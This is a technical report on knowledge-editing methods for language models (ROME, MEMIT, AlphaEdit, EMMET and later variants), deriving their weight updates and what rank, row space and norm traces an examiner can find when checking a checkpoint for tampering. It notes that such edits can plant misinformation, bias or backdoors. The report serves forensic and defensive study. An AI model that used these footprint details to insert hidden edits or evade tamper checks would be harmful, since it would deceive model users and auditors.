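# AlphaEdit, EMMET and other knowledge-preserving model editors: what traces they leave in the weights

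## What do ROME and MEMIT change in a model's weights?

Knowledge editing changes particular facts in a trained language model without retraining it. A language model uses millions or billions of stored numbers, its weights, to compute probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). Locate-then-edit methods, the mainstream family of editors, add a calculated correction to a few of the matrices that hold those weights. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one fact at a time. Later that year, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which changes thousands of facts at once.

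Newer editors keep this method, and most are designed to keep the correction from disturbing everything else the model has learned. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) projects the correction onto directions that ordinary text hardly uses. RECT and PRUNE restrain it in other ways. EMMET, introduced in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024), instead extends ROME to edit many facts at once while still requiring an exact fit for each. Whether any of the four leaves a fainter trace than ROME or MEMIT is a separate question, which matters to anyone checking a downloaded model for tampering.

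In this report, the base model is the model before editing, and the edited checkpoint is the file of weights afterwards. An examiner is anyone who inspects a checkpoint to learn whether it was edited, how it was edited, or what was changed. The weight difference, ΔW, is a matrix in the edited checkpoint minus the same matrix in the base model. The edit's footprint is everything measurable about ΔW, such as its size and the layers where it appears.

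### The output matrix as a store of facts

GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Meng and colleagues represent this fact as a triple of subject (Space Needle), relation (location) and object (Seattle). Their worked example changes the object to Paris.

GPT-2 XL is a transformer, a stack of 48 layers. Each token has a vector, the hidden state, and every layer adds two further vectors to it. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The other comes from the feed-forward block, which works on one token at a time and consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. The first matrix and the nonlinear function turn the hidden state into a longer vector, the key k. The second matrix, the output matrix W, turns the key into the vector that the block adds to the hidden state,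 the value v:

v = W k

In GPT-2 XL, a hidden state has 1,600 entries and a key has 6,400, so W is a 1,600 × 6,400 matrix with about 10.2 million entries. ROME and MEMIT change only matrices of this kind.

Both methods treat W as a linear associative memory, an idea from the early 1970s. The assumption is that training has found a W for which WK is close to V, where the columns of K are keys and the columns of V are their values. When the model reads "Space Needle", the key that enters W at the last token of the name encodes the subject, and the value that comes out encodes facts about it, including its location in Seattle. Because W uses the same ten million entries for every key and no single entry holds the fact, an editor cannot change the fact by overwriting one entry, and a change meant for the Space Needle can affect other subjects.

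Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose a layer. They ran each prompt through the model normally, then with random noise on the subject's tokens, which tended to make the model lose the fact, and then with the noise but with one internal vector restored to its value from the normal run. If restoring a vector brings "Seattle" back, that vector helps the model recall it. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring one hidden state at layer 15, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of them. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs over a run of ten layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. ROME therefore edits GPT-2 XL at layer 18, near the centre of the feed-forward effect. Edits at that layer also generalized best to new wordings.

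Tracing is a debatable guide, since *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports surprising differences between what tracing shows and how editing behaves. That paper also lists layer 6 as ROME's default for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, while the MEMIT paper lists layer 5, perhaps only because one counts layers from one and the other from zero. It is safer for an examiner to check every layer than to rely on a published number.

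### One fact: the ROME update

To change the Space Needle's location in the model, ROME needs a key and a new value. It computes the key by running short texts through the model, each with a different random opening followed by "Space Needle", and averaging the vectors that enter W at the last token of the name. Averaging makes the key fit the subject in varied contexts. Without the random openings, a combined score for edit quality fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

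To find the value, ROME replaces W's output at that token with a trial vector and adjusts it by gradient descent, in small steps that each reduce an error, until the model favours "Paris". A second term in the error penalises any change in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower. The search takes at most 20 steps and does not change the weights. It yields the wanted value, v\*. The difference between v\* and W's current output is the residual, r = v\* − W k.

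What remains is to change W so that k produces v\* exactly while the outputs for other keys move as little as possible, measured by the sum of squared changes. This problem has an exact solution:

ΔW = r kᵀ C⁻¹ / (kᵀ C⁻¹ k)

Here kᵀ is the key written as a row. C is the covariance matrix K₀K₀ᵀ, built from the preserved keys K₀, a sample representing all the knowledge the edit should preserve. Meng and colleagues took 100,000 of these keys from Wikipedia text, using every token and not only the names of subjects. C measures how strongly ordinary text uses each direction in key space, so its inverse, C⁻¹, gives the most weight to rarely used directions. The denominator is a single number that scales the update so that multiplying ΔW by k cancels the fraction and leaves r. The fit, the share of the residual that the update delivers for the edited key, is therefore 1.

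A two-dimensional example shows what C does. Suppose C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so keys from ordinary text are typically much larger along the first direction than the second, and let the edited key be (1, 1). Then kᵀC⁻¹ is (0.01, 1) and the denominator is 1.01. The edit changes the output for an unrelated key (1, 0) by about 1% of the residual, and the output for (0, 1) by about 99%. The update therefore acts mostly along the second direction, which ordinary text uses less, but it still slightly changes outputs for keys along the first.

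The formula multiplies a column, r, by a row, kᵀC⁻¹. Every row of ΔW is therefore a multiple of kᵀC⁻¹, and every column is a multiple of r. The rank of a matrix is the number of its linearly independent rows, so ROME's update has rank one. In GPT-2 XL, an edit can alter all ten million entries of the matrix, but 8,000 numbers determine every change, 1,600 in r and 6,400 in kᵀC⁻¹.

### Thousands of facts: the MEMIT update

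Running ROME over and over does not scale. After 10,000 successive edits to GPT-J, Meng and colleagues found the new object more probable than the old one in 50.2% of cases, about the rate of a coin toss. MEMIT gives up the demand for an exact fit and minimises two errors together, one on the N new facts and one on the preserved keys. With the new keys side by side in K and their residuals side by side in R, the solution is:

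ΔW = R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

The scale of C matters in MEMIT, whereas it cancels in ROME's formula. MEMIT multiplies the average of kkᵀ over the preserved keys by a weight λ (15,000 for GPT-J) and uses the result as C. In the MEMIT paper's tests, a larger λ preserved unrelated facts better but made edits succeed less often.

For a single fact in a single layer, MEMIT's formula is the same as ROME's except that the denominator is 1 + s instead of s, where s = kᵀC⁻¹k. The two updates therefore point in the same direction and differ only in length. The fraction of the requested change that MEMIT makes is s/(1 + s), which is always less than 1 and is about one half in the toy case. With real models and the usual settings, this shortfall seems to matter little. Gupta and colleagues compared the two methods on 1,000 single edits confined to one layer and got combined scores of 89.57 for ROME and 89.51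 for MEMIT on GPT-2 XL.

MEMIT also spreads its changes over several layers, because smaller changes to each matrix should make the edit more robust. For every fact, it first uses gradient descent again to find the hidden state that the topmost layer of the range should produce at the end of the subject's name. It then works upwards through the range. At layer l, the residual is the remaining gap between the current and target hidden states divided by L − l + 1, where L is the topmost layer. On GPT-J the range is layers 3 to 8, so the residual is a sixth of the gap at layer 3, a fifth of what is left at layer 4, and the whole remainder at layer 8. MEMIT recomputes the keys and the gap after each step because changing one layer alters the hidden states above it. Fang and colleagues edit layers 13 to 17 in GPT-2 XL and layers 4 to 8 in the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.

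ROME thus usually alters one matrix, while MEMIT usually alters a run of five or six neighbouring ones. This difference reflects only how the methods are customarily used. Gupta and colleagues point out that spreading an edit across layers is separate from the update formula, so either method's update can be spread over several layers or confined to one. MEMIT still handled batches of 1,024 facts on GPT-2 XL and 4,096 on GPT-J when confined to a single layer.

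A batch of N facts normally gives ΔW rank N in each edited matrix. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, prove this for the case where the N keys are linearly independent and so are the N residuals; the inverse in the formula does not change the rank. They argue that independence rarely fails in spaces with thousands of dimensions unless N is close to the size of the matrix. In GPT-2 XL, where W has 1,600 rows, the rank cannot exceed 1,600, so it would not reveal how many facts were in a batch of 10,000.

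The way MEMIT computes keys suggests another exception. It uses texts that end with the subject, before any relation appears. Two facts about the Space Needle, such as its city and its architect, would therefore share one key if the random openings were the same, and together they would add one to the rank, not two. In such batches, the rank reflects the number of subjects rather than the number of facts.

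### The size and shape of the difference

The common measure of the size of ΔW is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It shows how far an edit moved the matrix, but not in which direction.

For direction one needs the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each piece, v and u are unit vectors giving an input direction and an output direction, and the matrix maps v to u scaled by the singular value σ. The input directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are the output directions. By convention, the largest σ comes first. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and the sum of their squares is the squared Frobenius norm.

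A ROME edit has a single nonzero singular value, with left singular vector u along r and right singular vector v along C⁻¹k. A MEMIT batch of 100 facts about different subjects adds an update to each edited matrix with 100 nonzero singular values, and the rest are zero up to rounding error. This sharp drop to zero is conspicuous in the difference between the edited and original weights, but it doesn't appear in the edited matrix itself, because there the update is added to W, which already had up to 1,600 nonzero singular values.

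The row space of ΔW consists of all combinations of its rows, and these are the input directions to which ΔW responds. ΔW maps any key perpendicular to this space to zero, so the edit does not change the layer's output for that key. For ROME, the row space is a single line along C⁻¹k. For MEMIT, by an algebraic rearrangement that Sun and colleagues use, it consists of all combinations of C⁻¹k₁ to C⁻¹k_N. The residuals do not affect it as long as they are independent. The row space therefore reflects the edited subjects and the covariance of ordinary text, while the new objects affect the output side. Replacing "Paris" with "Rome" in the running example would not move the line. Sun and colleagues use this property to recover edited subjects.

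### What the examiner holds

Computing any of these quantities requires subtracting the base weights from the edited ones, which an examiner cannot always do. An examiner with both the base model and the edited checkpoint can compute ΔW for every matrix. Sun and colleagues call this white-box access, but their attacker also knows the editing algorithm and its settings, and has an estimate of C and a list of candidate subjects and prompts that includes the right ones. Without that additional information, an examiner can still determine the rank and size of ΔW and which layers were edited.

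An examiner who has only the edited checkpoint does not have ΔW. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) works under this restriction. It assumes access to the edited matrix and all the unedited weights, but not to the original matrix or any part of the edited fact.

With the third kind of access, the examiner can't see the weights and can only send prompts and see the probabilities of the answers. The gray-box attacker in Sun and colleagues has this kind of access, with one large advantage: it sees outputs from both before and after the edit. A customer who queries an edited model through a company's interface, with no earlier version to compare, has much less information.

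Comparing an edited model with its base model is often practical, because publishers of modified open models commonly name the public model they started from, and anyone can download that model and subtract its weights. One reason to do this is the risk of misuse. The original ROME and MEMIT papers both warn that their methods could insert false or damaging information. Youssef and colleagues list misinformation, bias and backdoors (hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour) among the documented abuses. They add that locate-then-edit methods are especially attractive to attackers, who need as little as one example per fact. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) concentrates on these methods for the same reason. An auditor could also use the subtraction to check that a release advertised as a factual correction contains only that correction. But when an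 honest publisher has edited a model to remove private data, as Sun and colleagues stress, the difference may point directly to what the publisher wanted to hide.

### How researchers score an edit

Nearly all the experiments on these editors use two datasets, CounterFact and zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction). CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built for ROME, has 21,919 records. Each record contains a false fact to insert, such as that the American football linebacker Percy Snow is a goaltender, two rewordings of the prompt, and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects that share the old answer and should keep it. If an edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location, for example, the model's answer for the Louvre should still be Paris. zsRE is an older question-answering dataset whose edits insert mostly true answers, each with a rephrased question and an unrelated one.

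Efficacy measures whether the edit worked on the prompt that the editor used. On CounterFact, it is the share of cases in which the new object has become more probable than the true one. This test is lenient because "Paris" only has to be more probable than "Seattle" and can still be less probable than some third word. On zsRE, the new answer must be the most probable one. Generalization, which some papers call the paraphrase score, is measured the same way on reworded prompts.

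Specificity measures how well an edit leaves other facts intact. On CounterFact it is the share of neighbouring prompts for which the model still finds the true object more probable than the newly inserted one. On zsRE it is accuracy on the unrelated question. Fang and colleagues describe the zsRE figure as the share of predictions that remain unchanged, but an unedited model would then score 100, and their unedited Llama 3 scores 31.89, so the figure makes sense only as accuracy. An edited model's score therefore means little without the unedited model's score for comparison. Many papers also report fluency, which drops when the model starts to repeat itself, and a combined score, which on CounterFact is the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalization and specificity.

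zsRE is the blunter instrument for damage. Its unrelated questions come from a huge range of facts, whereas an edit mostly spills over to similar subjects, as Meng and colleagues noted. MEMIT's results show the gap. After 10,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J, specificity stood at 26.6 against 27.0 before editing. After 10,000 CounterFact edits it had fallen from 83.5 to 73.7, though part of the contrast may come from the falsehood of the inserted facts. Efficacy in the CounterFact run was 98.9 and generalization 88.6. A single ROME edit to GPT-2 XL costs far less: averaged over 7,500 separate edits, specificity was 75.4 against 78.1 for the untouched model, with efficacy at 100.0 and generalization at 96.4.

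## How does AlphaEdit keep an edit away from preserved knowledge?

MEMIT minimises the error on the new facts and the error on the preserved keys together, so it always trades one against the other. Fang and colleagues argue that editors usually favour the new facts too much, and that the damage accumulates over many successive edits. AlphaEdit removes the preserved keys from this trade-off by finding the input directions that ordinary text uses and letting the weight difference, ΔW, respond only to the others. This requires the base model, which an examiner would also need to check ΔW against the formulas below.

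### Building the projection

AlphaEdit starts from the same matrix C = K₀K₀ᵀ as ROME and MEMIT, computed from Wikipedia text. Fang and colleagues describe the sample as 100,000 randomly chosen triples of subject, relation and object, which would give K₀ 100,000 columns. The number can be far larger, because every token of a text produces a key. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed the ROME paper's protocol with 100,000 pieces of Wikipedia text and obtained about 40 million keys. Working with C avoids storing them all, because C has only as many rows and columns as a key has entries, which is 14,336 in the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 and 16,384 in GPT-J.

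AlphaEdit then splits C into eigenvectors and eigenvalues. The eigenvectors are perpendicular unit vectors that together span key space, and multiplying one of them by C only stretches it, by a factor called its eigenvalue. For an eigenvector u of this particular matrix, the eigenvalue has a concrete meaning:

uᵀCu = uᵀK₀K₀ᵀu = ‖K₀ᵀu‖²

Each entry of K₀ᵀu is the component of one preserved key along u, so the eigenvalue is the sum of the squares of these components. It is large when ordinary text uses the direction u heavily, and zero only when no preserved key has a component along u. The search for unused directions can therefore use C instead of the much larger K₀.

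Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat everything up to a cutoff of 10⁻² as zero. They discard the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues exceed the cutoff, put the others side by side in a matrix Û, and form the projection:

P = ÛÛᵀ

Multiplying a key by P keeps the part that lies along the retained eigenvectors and removes the rest. Projecting a second time changes nothing (P² = P), and P is symmetric.

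In the earlier two-dimensional example, C had 100 and 1 on its diagonal. Both numbers exceed the cutoff, so P would be zero and AlphaEdit could not edit anything. If the 1 were 0.001, P would keep the second direction and delete the first, and the edited key (1, 1) would become (0, 1).

P does not depend on the facts to be edited, so an editor computes it once for each layer of a model and reuses it. In *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), this one-off work of collecting the statistics and decomposing them took 10.8 hours on one graphics card, while each batch of 100 edits took a little over three minutes.

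### Solving for the update

AlphaEdit requires the weight difference to have the form ΔW = ΔP, where Δ can be any matrix of the right size. Suppose for now that every retained eigenvalue is exactly zero. Then K₀ᵀu = 0 for every column u of Û, and therefore PK₀ = 0. For the preserved keys, the edited matrix returns

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + Δ(PK₀) = WK₀

whatever Δ is. The outputs for these keys, and for any linear combination of them, stay exactly as they were. Under this assumption, as Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, point out, even a very large update could not disturb them.

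Since the form of the update now protects the preserved keys, the objective no longer needs a term for them. AlphaEdit chooses Δ to minimise

‖(W + ΔP)K − V‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

where K holds the new keys and V their wanted values. The first term is the error on the new facts. The second, the ridge term, penalises the size of the weight difference. The third protects earlier edits, whose keys make up Kₚ. It starts out as the error on those edits, ‖(W + ΔP)Kₚ − Vₚ‖², and simplifies to ‖ΔPKₚ‖² if the current matrix already returns the earlier target values Vₚ exactly. The ridge term normally stops an edit just short of its target, so this simplification is slightly off from the second batch onwards.

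Setting the derivative to zero gives

ΔP(KₚKₚᵀP + KKᵀP + I) = RKᵀP

and hence the formula that the method applies:

ΔW = RKᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + KKᵀP + I)⁻¹

The identity matrix I comes from the ridge term and guarantees that the inverse exists. Fang and colleagues prove this by treating KKᵀP as positive semidefinite. That step is not rigorous, because a product of two symmetric matrices need not be symmetric, but the conclusion holds. KKᵀP has the same nonzero eigenvalues as PKKᵀP, which is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. The same is true with the Kₚ term added, so adding I makes every eigenvalue at least 1.

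The ridge term also limits how far a single edit can move the weights. Give it a weight α, which is 1 in the formula above. For one fact and no earlier edits, the update becomes

ΔW = r(Pk)ᵀ / (α + kᵀPk)

and the fit is kᵀPk / (α + kᵀPk). In the modified two-dimensional example, kᵀPk is 1, so with α = 1 the edit delivers half of the residual, and the output for the key (1, 0) does not change at all. However long or short the projected key is, the Frobenius norm of this update cannot exceed the length of r divided by 2√α. With α = 1 the ceiling is half the length of the residual. With α = 10⁻⁵ it is about 158 times that length, and an edit comes close to it when the projection leaves very little of its key.

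A key that lies mostly along heavily used directions therefore gets a weak edit under the usual α. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) makes the same point, but writes AlphaEdit as a finished MEMIT update multiplied by P. For one fact, projecting a MEMIT update gives rows along PC⁻¹k, whereas solving within the null space from the start gives rows along Pk. An examiner trying to match ΔW to a formula would need to know which version the editor ran.

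For a single batch, Sun and colleagues rewrite AlphaEdit's update as

ΔW = R(I + KᵀPK)⁻¹KᵀP

Because the expression for ΔW ends in KᵀP, every row of ΔW is a linear combination of the projected keys Pk₁ to Pk_N. The update still has rank N if the projected keys are linearly independent and the residuals are too. AlphaEdit thus changes the directions in the row space from MEMIT's C⁻¹k to Pk but keeps its dimension the same.

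Earlier edits enter the formula only through KₚKₚᵀ, so the editor can keep this matrix as a running sum and discard the individual keys. The formula penalizes changes to earlier edits but still allows them, so a new edit may disturb an old one if that improves the fit enough. When a new key resembles an old one, the formula subtracts multiples of the old projected key from the rows of the update. The rows of a later batch's update can therefore combine projected keys from new and old subjects, but the accumulated ΔW stays within the span of all the projected keys.

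### Where the guarantee becomes approximate

An exact guarantee would rule out many useful edits. Suppose the Wikipedia sample mentions the Space Needle, and its key k is one of the columns of K₀. Then PK₀ = 0 implies Pk = 0, so AlphaEdit cannot change the model's answer about the Space Needle's location to Paris. A sample with several times more keys than key space has dimensions also probably spans the whole space, leaving no exact null space. The cutoff makes editing possible by treating directions that ordinary text uses only slightly as unused.

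The definition of P also shows how much disturbance this lets through. No retained eigenvalue exceeds the cutoff τ, so

‖ΔPK₀‖² ≤ τ‖ΔP‖²

The summed squared change in the preserved outputs is at most the cutoff τ times the squared Frobenius norm of the weight difference ΔW. With τ = 0.01, that limit is 0.01 when ΔW has norm 1 and 1 when it has norm 10. A long series of edits that keeps enlarging ΔW therefore weakens the protection.

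These numbers depend on the scale of C, which Fang and colleagues write as a sum over keys. *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an average over token positions, so the bound applies to the average change per key. For a sample of 40 million keys, the sum is 40 million times the average, and the same cutoff applied to the sum would leave far fewer directions open to editing.

In the instruction-tuned version of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, one of the models in the original tests, Yang and colleagues found that only a few dozen directions exceed the cutoff at the usual settings. P therefore keeps well over 99% of the 14,336 dimensions and is almost the identity matrix. They found that P was also close to the identity across the edited layers of the other models they examined. GPT-J may well be similar, since Liu and colleagues found that the singular values of K₀ decline steeply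 in both GPT-J and Llama 3, with the top 1% making up more than 23% of the total.

A projection close to the identity could still matter, because a few dozen directions can account for much of a key's length. Yang and colleagues tested this by removing the projection P from AlphaEdit while keeping the ridge weight the same. On about 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, in batches of 100, efficacy, generalization and specificity were nearly the same with and without P over most of the range of ridge weights. The version without P uses no information about Wikipedia text, so only the ridge term and the earlier keys constrain its edits.

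With a ridge weight of 10⁻⁵, the weight difference grew by many orders of magnitude from batch to batch and the scores collapsed, while at 10⁻³ and above the difference stayed bounded. Lowering the cutoff, so that P deletes more directions, improved specificity but sharply reduced efficacy and generalization. Yang and colleagues conclude that the deleted directions also carry information the edits need. The proof that PK₀ = 0 is sound, but at the default cutoff it covers only a few dozen directions, and these tests suggest that preservation comes mostly from the limit on the update's size.

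Researchers use very different ridge weights. The published formula implies 1, and Yang and colleagues also give 1 as the published value. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) ran the released code with 1 and 10, and the results on Llama 3.1 differed considerably. *SCAN* (2026) used 10 for Llama 3.1, 100 for Qwen3-8B and 500 for Gemma2-2B. Both papers set the cutoff to 0.02, twice the figure in the AlphaEdit paper. It is unclear from these accounts which ridge weight the released code uses by default, so an examiner who wants to reproduce a suspected edit should try several.

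The protection is also limited by the text sampled to compute C. Wikipedia contains little mathematics or program code, so a direction can appear unused in C even when the model relies on it for arithmetic. Kwon and colleagues tested this by inserting 2,000 facts into OLMo-2, an open model with public training data, using different texts to compute C. With Wikipedia, the edited model solved 35.2% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems and 14.0% of the HumanEval programming tasks. With a sample of the model's own pretraining data, it solved 48.5% and 23.8%. They used MEMIT for this comparison, but AlphaEdit derives P from the same matrix, so it can also fail to protect directions that the sample text rarely uses.

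The projection P also doesn't protect other facts about the edited subject, such as the Space Needle's architect. These facts share the edited key, so only the penalty used in the search for the new value can protect them.

AlphaEdit normally edits five or six layers, each with its own K₀ and P. Because the protection is not exact, the first edited layer's outputs for preserved text can shift slightly. The next layer then receives keys that differ from those in its K₀, so its projection fits them slightly less well, and errors can build up from layer to layer. Exact protection would prevent this, because each edited layer would return the same values for preserved text and the next would receive the same keys as before.

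The same thing happens over time, because the editor computes each P once, from the base model, and keeps using it as the weights change. Suresh and Hariharan describe the guarantee as local to that snapshot of the weights, and add that it assumes the right token and module were chosen for the key. In their tests, performance held for up to 3,000 successive edits and declined after about 5,000.

### Where the projection came from and how later editors change it

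Null-space projection came to knowledge editing from continual learning, which studies how a network can learn tasks in sequence without forgetting earlier ones. Fang and colleagues credit Adam-NSCL, a 2021 method by Shipeng Wang and others that projects each training step into the approximate null space of a covariance matrix computed from each layer's inputs during earlier tasks. AlphaEdit uses Wikipedia text in place of the earlier tasks and solves for the whole update at once instead of taking many small steps. Adam-NSCL also adds each finished task to its covariance, while AlphaEdit keeps P fixed and protects its own earlier edits through the softer penalty on Kₚ.

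Several later editors restore the missing step. In Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEdit*, the projection shrinks after every batch. The editor projects the keys of the batch it has just edited, finds the main directions Q among them, and removes those too:

P_new = P_old − QQᵀ

The term with Kₚ then drops out of the objective, and the next batch uses the single-batch formula, R(I + KᵀPK)⁻¹KᵀP, with the new P. Lyu and colleagues justify the change by showing that ‖PKₚ‖ grows steadily under AlphaEdit, which they call null-space drift. The name overstates the finding, because Kₚ gains columns with every batch and the norm would grow even if the null space did not change. The growth does show that the penalty on earlier edits becomes stronger and leaves less room for new ones.

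EvoEdit's firmer protection leaves less room for later edits. If each fact took up one direction, 10,000 edits would use about 70% of the dimensions in Llama 3. A second edit to the same subject would largely fail because the projection has already removed that subject's key, except for whatever the threshold for Q lets through. The method would also leave a distinctive pattern in the weights. Ignoring that threshold, the updates from successive batches have mutually perpendicular row spaces, which AlphaEdit's formula does not produce.

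According to Lyu and colleagues, the related editor LangEdit recomputes the whole null space after each edit from a covariance that includes the new keys. They criticise this as numerically unstable, because rounding errors swamp the smallest singular values, which define the null space. BetaEdit, according to Liu and colleagues, also lets the null space change, and tries to reduce the leakage caused by treating small eigenvalues as zero. KDE, a 2025 method that Yang and colleagues discuss, uses an orthogonal projection to separate past from current knowledge.

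GEDIT, the editor that Liu and colleagues propose, changes both the cutoff and the ridge term. In place of a fixed eigenvalue, it sets aside as many leading directions as it takes to cover a given share of the variation in ordinary keys, for example 85%. The columns of a matrix M span what remains. The update is

ΔW = RKᵀM(Mᵀ(KKᵀ + μD)M)⁻¹Mᵀ

If the columns of M are perpendicular unit vectors and D is the identity, this is AlphaEdit's update for a single batch with ridge weight μ. Liu and colleagues instead build D from the average key and the variation in each key entry that the leading directions don't explain, so that the penalty is heavier where ordinary keys still vary. They also adjust μ for each edit, making it smaller for facts that would otherwise be hard to edit because their keys lie in heavily used directions.

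Moir keeps AlphaEdit's formula and changes only the text used to compute C. The model generates this text, starting each passage from one random token, because starting from the usual beginning-of-text marker produced too many stock openings such as "Certainly!". After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits, Qwen3-8B solved 79.9% of the GSM8K problems when P came from this text and 10.9% when P came from Wikipedia. This gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that the projection makes little difference. However, Yang and colleagues' experiment without P used a different model, Llama 3, and a different number of edits. It also tested the edited facts and their neighbours, where the projection could have little effect while still protecting arithmetic.

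Two editors from 2026 move the constraint away from the keys altogether. CrispEdit, in the description that Yang and colleagues give, estimates how sharply the model's performance reacts to changes in the weights, and confines edits to directions in which it hardly reacts. FisherEdit, their own method, drops P and puts a separate price on every entry of the matrix. Its objective replaces the ridge term with α‖√F ⊙ ΔW‖², where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. F records how strongly the model's error on 1,000 exam questions responds to each weight. Each row i of the update then has its own solution:

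ΔWᵢ = RᵢKᵀ(KKᵀ + KₚKₚᵀ + αDᵢ)⁻¹

Here Dᵢ is the diagonal matrix with row i of F on its diagonal. Because Dᵢ differs from row to row, the rows of ΔW no longer share one small row space. A single edited fact gives a weight difference of rank one under ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, but here it can give one of much higher rank. An examiner who subtracts the base model's weights and counts the nonzero singular values would then badly overestimate the number of edited facts. How quickly the singular values fall depends on F, and in one layer of Llama 3 the largest 1% of F's entries hold 16.8% of the total.

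## What do equality constraints and penalties do to the update?

AlphaEdit limits which input directions ΔW can act on. EMMET changes how strictly the update must reach its targets, while RECT and PRUNE reduce an update that another editor has already computed. An examiner needs both the base model and the edited checkpoint to see any of these effects in ΔW.

### One objective for ROME, EMMET and MEMIT

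Gupta and colleagues showed that ROME and MEMIT pursue the same two aims, which they call preservation and memorization. The edited matrix should return nearly the old values for the preserved keys K₀, and it should return the wanted values for the new keys K. Each aim has its own error:

preservation error = ‖ΔW K₀‖²

memorization error = ‖ΔW K − R‖²

ROME constrains the memorization error to zero and minimises the preservation error, while MEMIT minimises a weighted sum of the two. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* gives the usual reason for relaxing the constraint: thousands of equality constraints would probably conflict with each other or badly damage the model. EMMET (Equality-constrained Mass Model Editing algorithm for Transformers) still constrains the memorization error to zero for every fact in a batch.

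Its solution comes from Lagrange multipliers, a standard way to minimise a quantity under exact constraints. Each fact i gets a vector of multipliers λᵢ, and Λ holds these vectors side by side. Setting the derivative of

½‖ΔW K₀‖² − Σ λᵢᵀ(ΔW kᵢ − rᵢ)

to zero gives ΔW C = ΛKᵀ, and therefore ΔW = ΛKᵀC⁻¹. The multipliers are still unknown, but the constraint ΔW K = R fixes them:

R = ΛKᵀC⁻¹K = ΛM, where M = KᵀC⁻¹K

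M has one row and one column per fact. Its diagonal holds the number s = kᵀC⁻¹k for each key, and its other entries measure how much two keys overlap once C⁻¹ has discounted the directions that ordinary text uses heavily. If M has an inverse, Λ = RM⁻¹ and the update is

ΔW = R M⁻¹ Kᵀ C⁻¹

For one fact, M is just the number s and the formula is ROME's.

M has an inverse only if the new keys are linearly independent. If the facts about the Space Needle's city and architect share a key, EMMET would have to produce two different outputs from the same input, which no matrix can do. Gupta and colleagues suggest checking for such facts and removing them from the batch. In their experiments M always had an inverse, but its largest eigenvalue was often so much bigger than its smallest that rounding errors made the inverse unreliable. They therefore replaced M with M + αI and set α to 0.1, which means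 EMMET no longer meets its equality constraint exactly.

### The updates in one form

MEMIT's formula, RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹, looks quite different because it inverts a matrix as large as key space. The resemblance appears after one multiplication:

KᵀC⁻¹(C + KKᵀ) = Kᵀ + MKᵀ = (I + M)Kᵀ

Multiplying both sides by (I + M)⁻¹ on the left and by (C + KKᵀ)⁻¹ on the right gives Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹ = (I + M)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹. The three batch editors then line up, with AlphaEdit shown for a first batch:

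| Editor | Update ΔW | Change for the edited keys, ΔW K |
|---|---|---|
| EMMET | R M⁻¹ KᵀC⁻¹ | R |
| MEMIT | R (I + M)⁻¹ KᵀC⁻¹ | R (I + M)⁻¹ M |
| AlphaEdit | R (I + KᵀPK)⁻¹ KᵀP | R (I + KᵀPK)⁻¹ KᵀPK |

In each update, the last factor supplies the input directions and R supplies the output directions. The inverse between them has one row and one column per fact, and it mixes and scales the facts' contributions.

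EMMET and MEMIT share the last factor, KᵀC⁻¹. Multiplying it by an invertible matrix only recombines its rows, so EMMET's update has the same row space as MEMIT's. If the keys and the residuals are linearly independent, the two updates also share their output directions and their rank. The equality constraint then changes the singular values and the singular vectors, but the vectors still span the same two spaces. This conclusion follows from the formulas; Gupta and colleagues did not measure rank, row space or singular values. It holds exactly only when both editors start from the same keys and residuals. When an editor changes several layers, this is true only at the first, because the hidden states differ above it.

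The scaling can differ more when the edited subjects are more alike. Suppose two keys are so similar that M has 100 on its diagonal and 99.9 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 199.9, for the part of the edit that the two facts have in common, and 0.1, for the part in which they differ. MEMIT delivers a fraction m/(1 + m) of the part with eigenvalue m, which is 99.5% of the common part and only 9% of the difference. EMMET with the exact constraint delivers both parts in full, but it must multiply the difference by 1/0.1 = 10. MEMIT multiplies it by 1/1.1, so that part of EMMET's update is 11 times as large. With α = 0.1, EMMET's multiplier drops to 5 and it delivers half the difference. A batch full of near-duplicate subjects should therefore give exact EMMET's update a few unusually large singular values, though nobody appears to have checked this on a real model.

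By the same arithmetic, MEMIT and AlphaEdit fall short by different amounts for different facts. *MetaKE* (Liu, Gao and Wu, 2026) computed the single-fact counterpart of m for 500 sampled facts. The value at the 95th percentile was 48.9 times the value at the 5th on zsRE, and four to five times on CounterFact.

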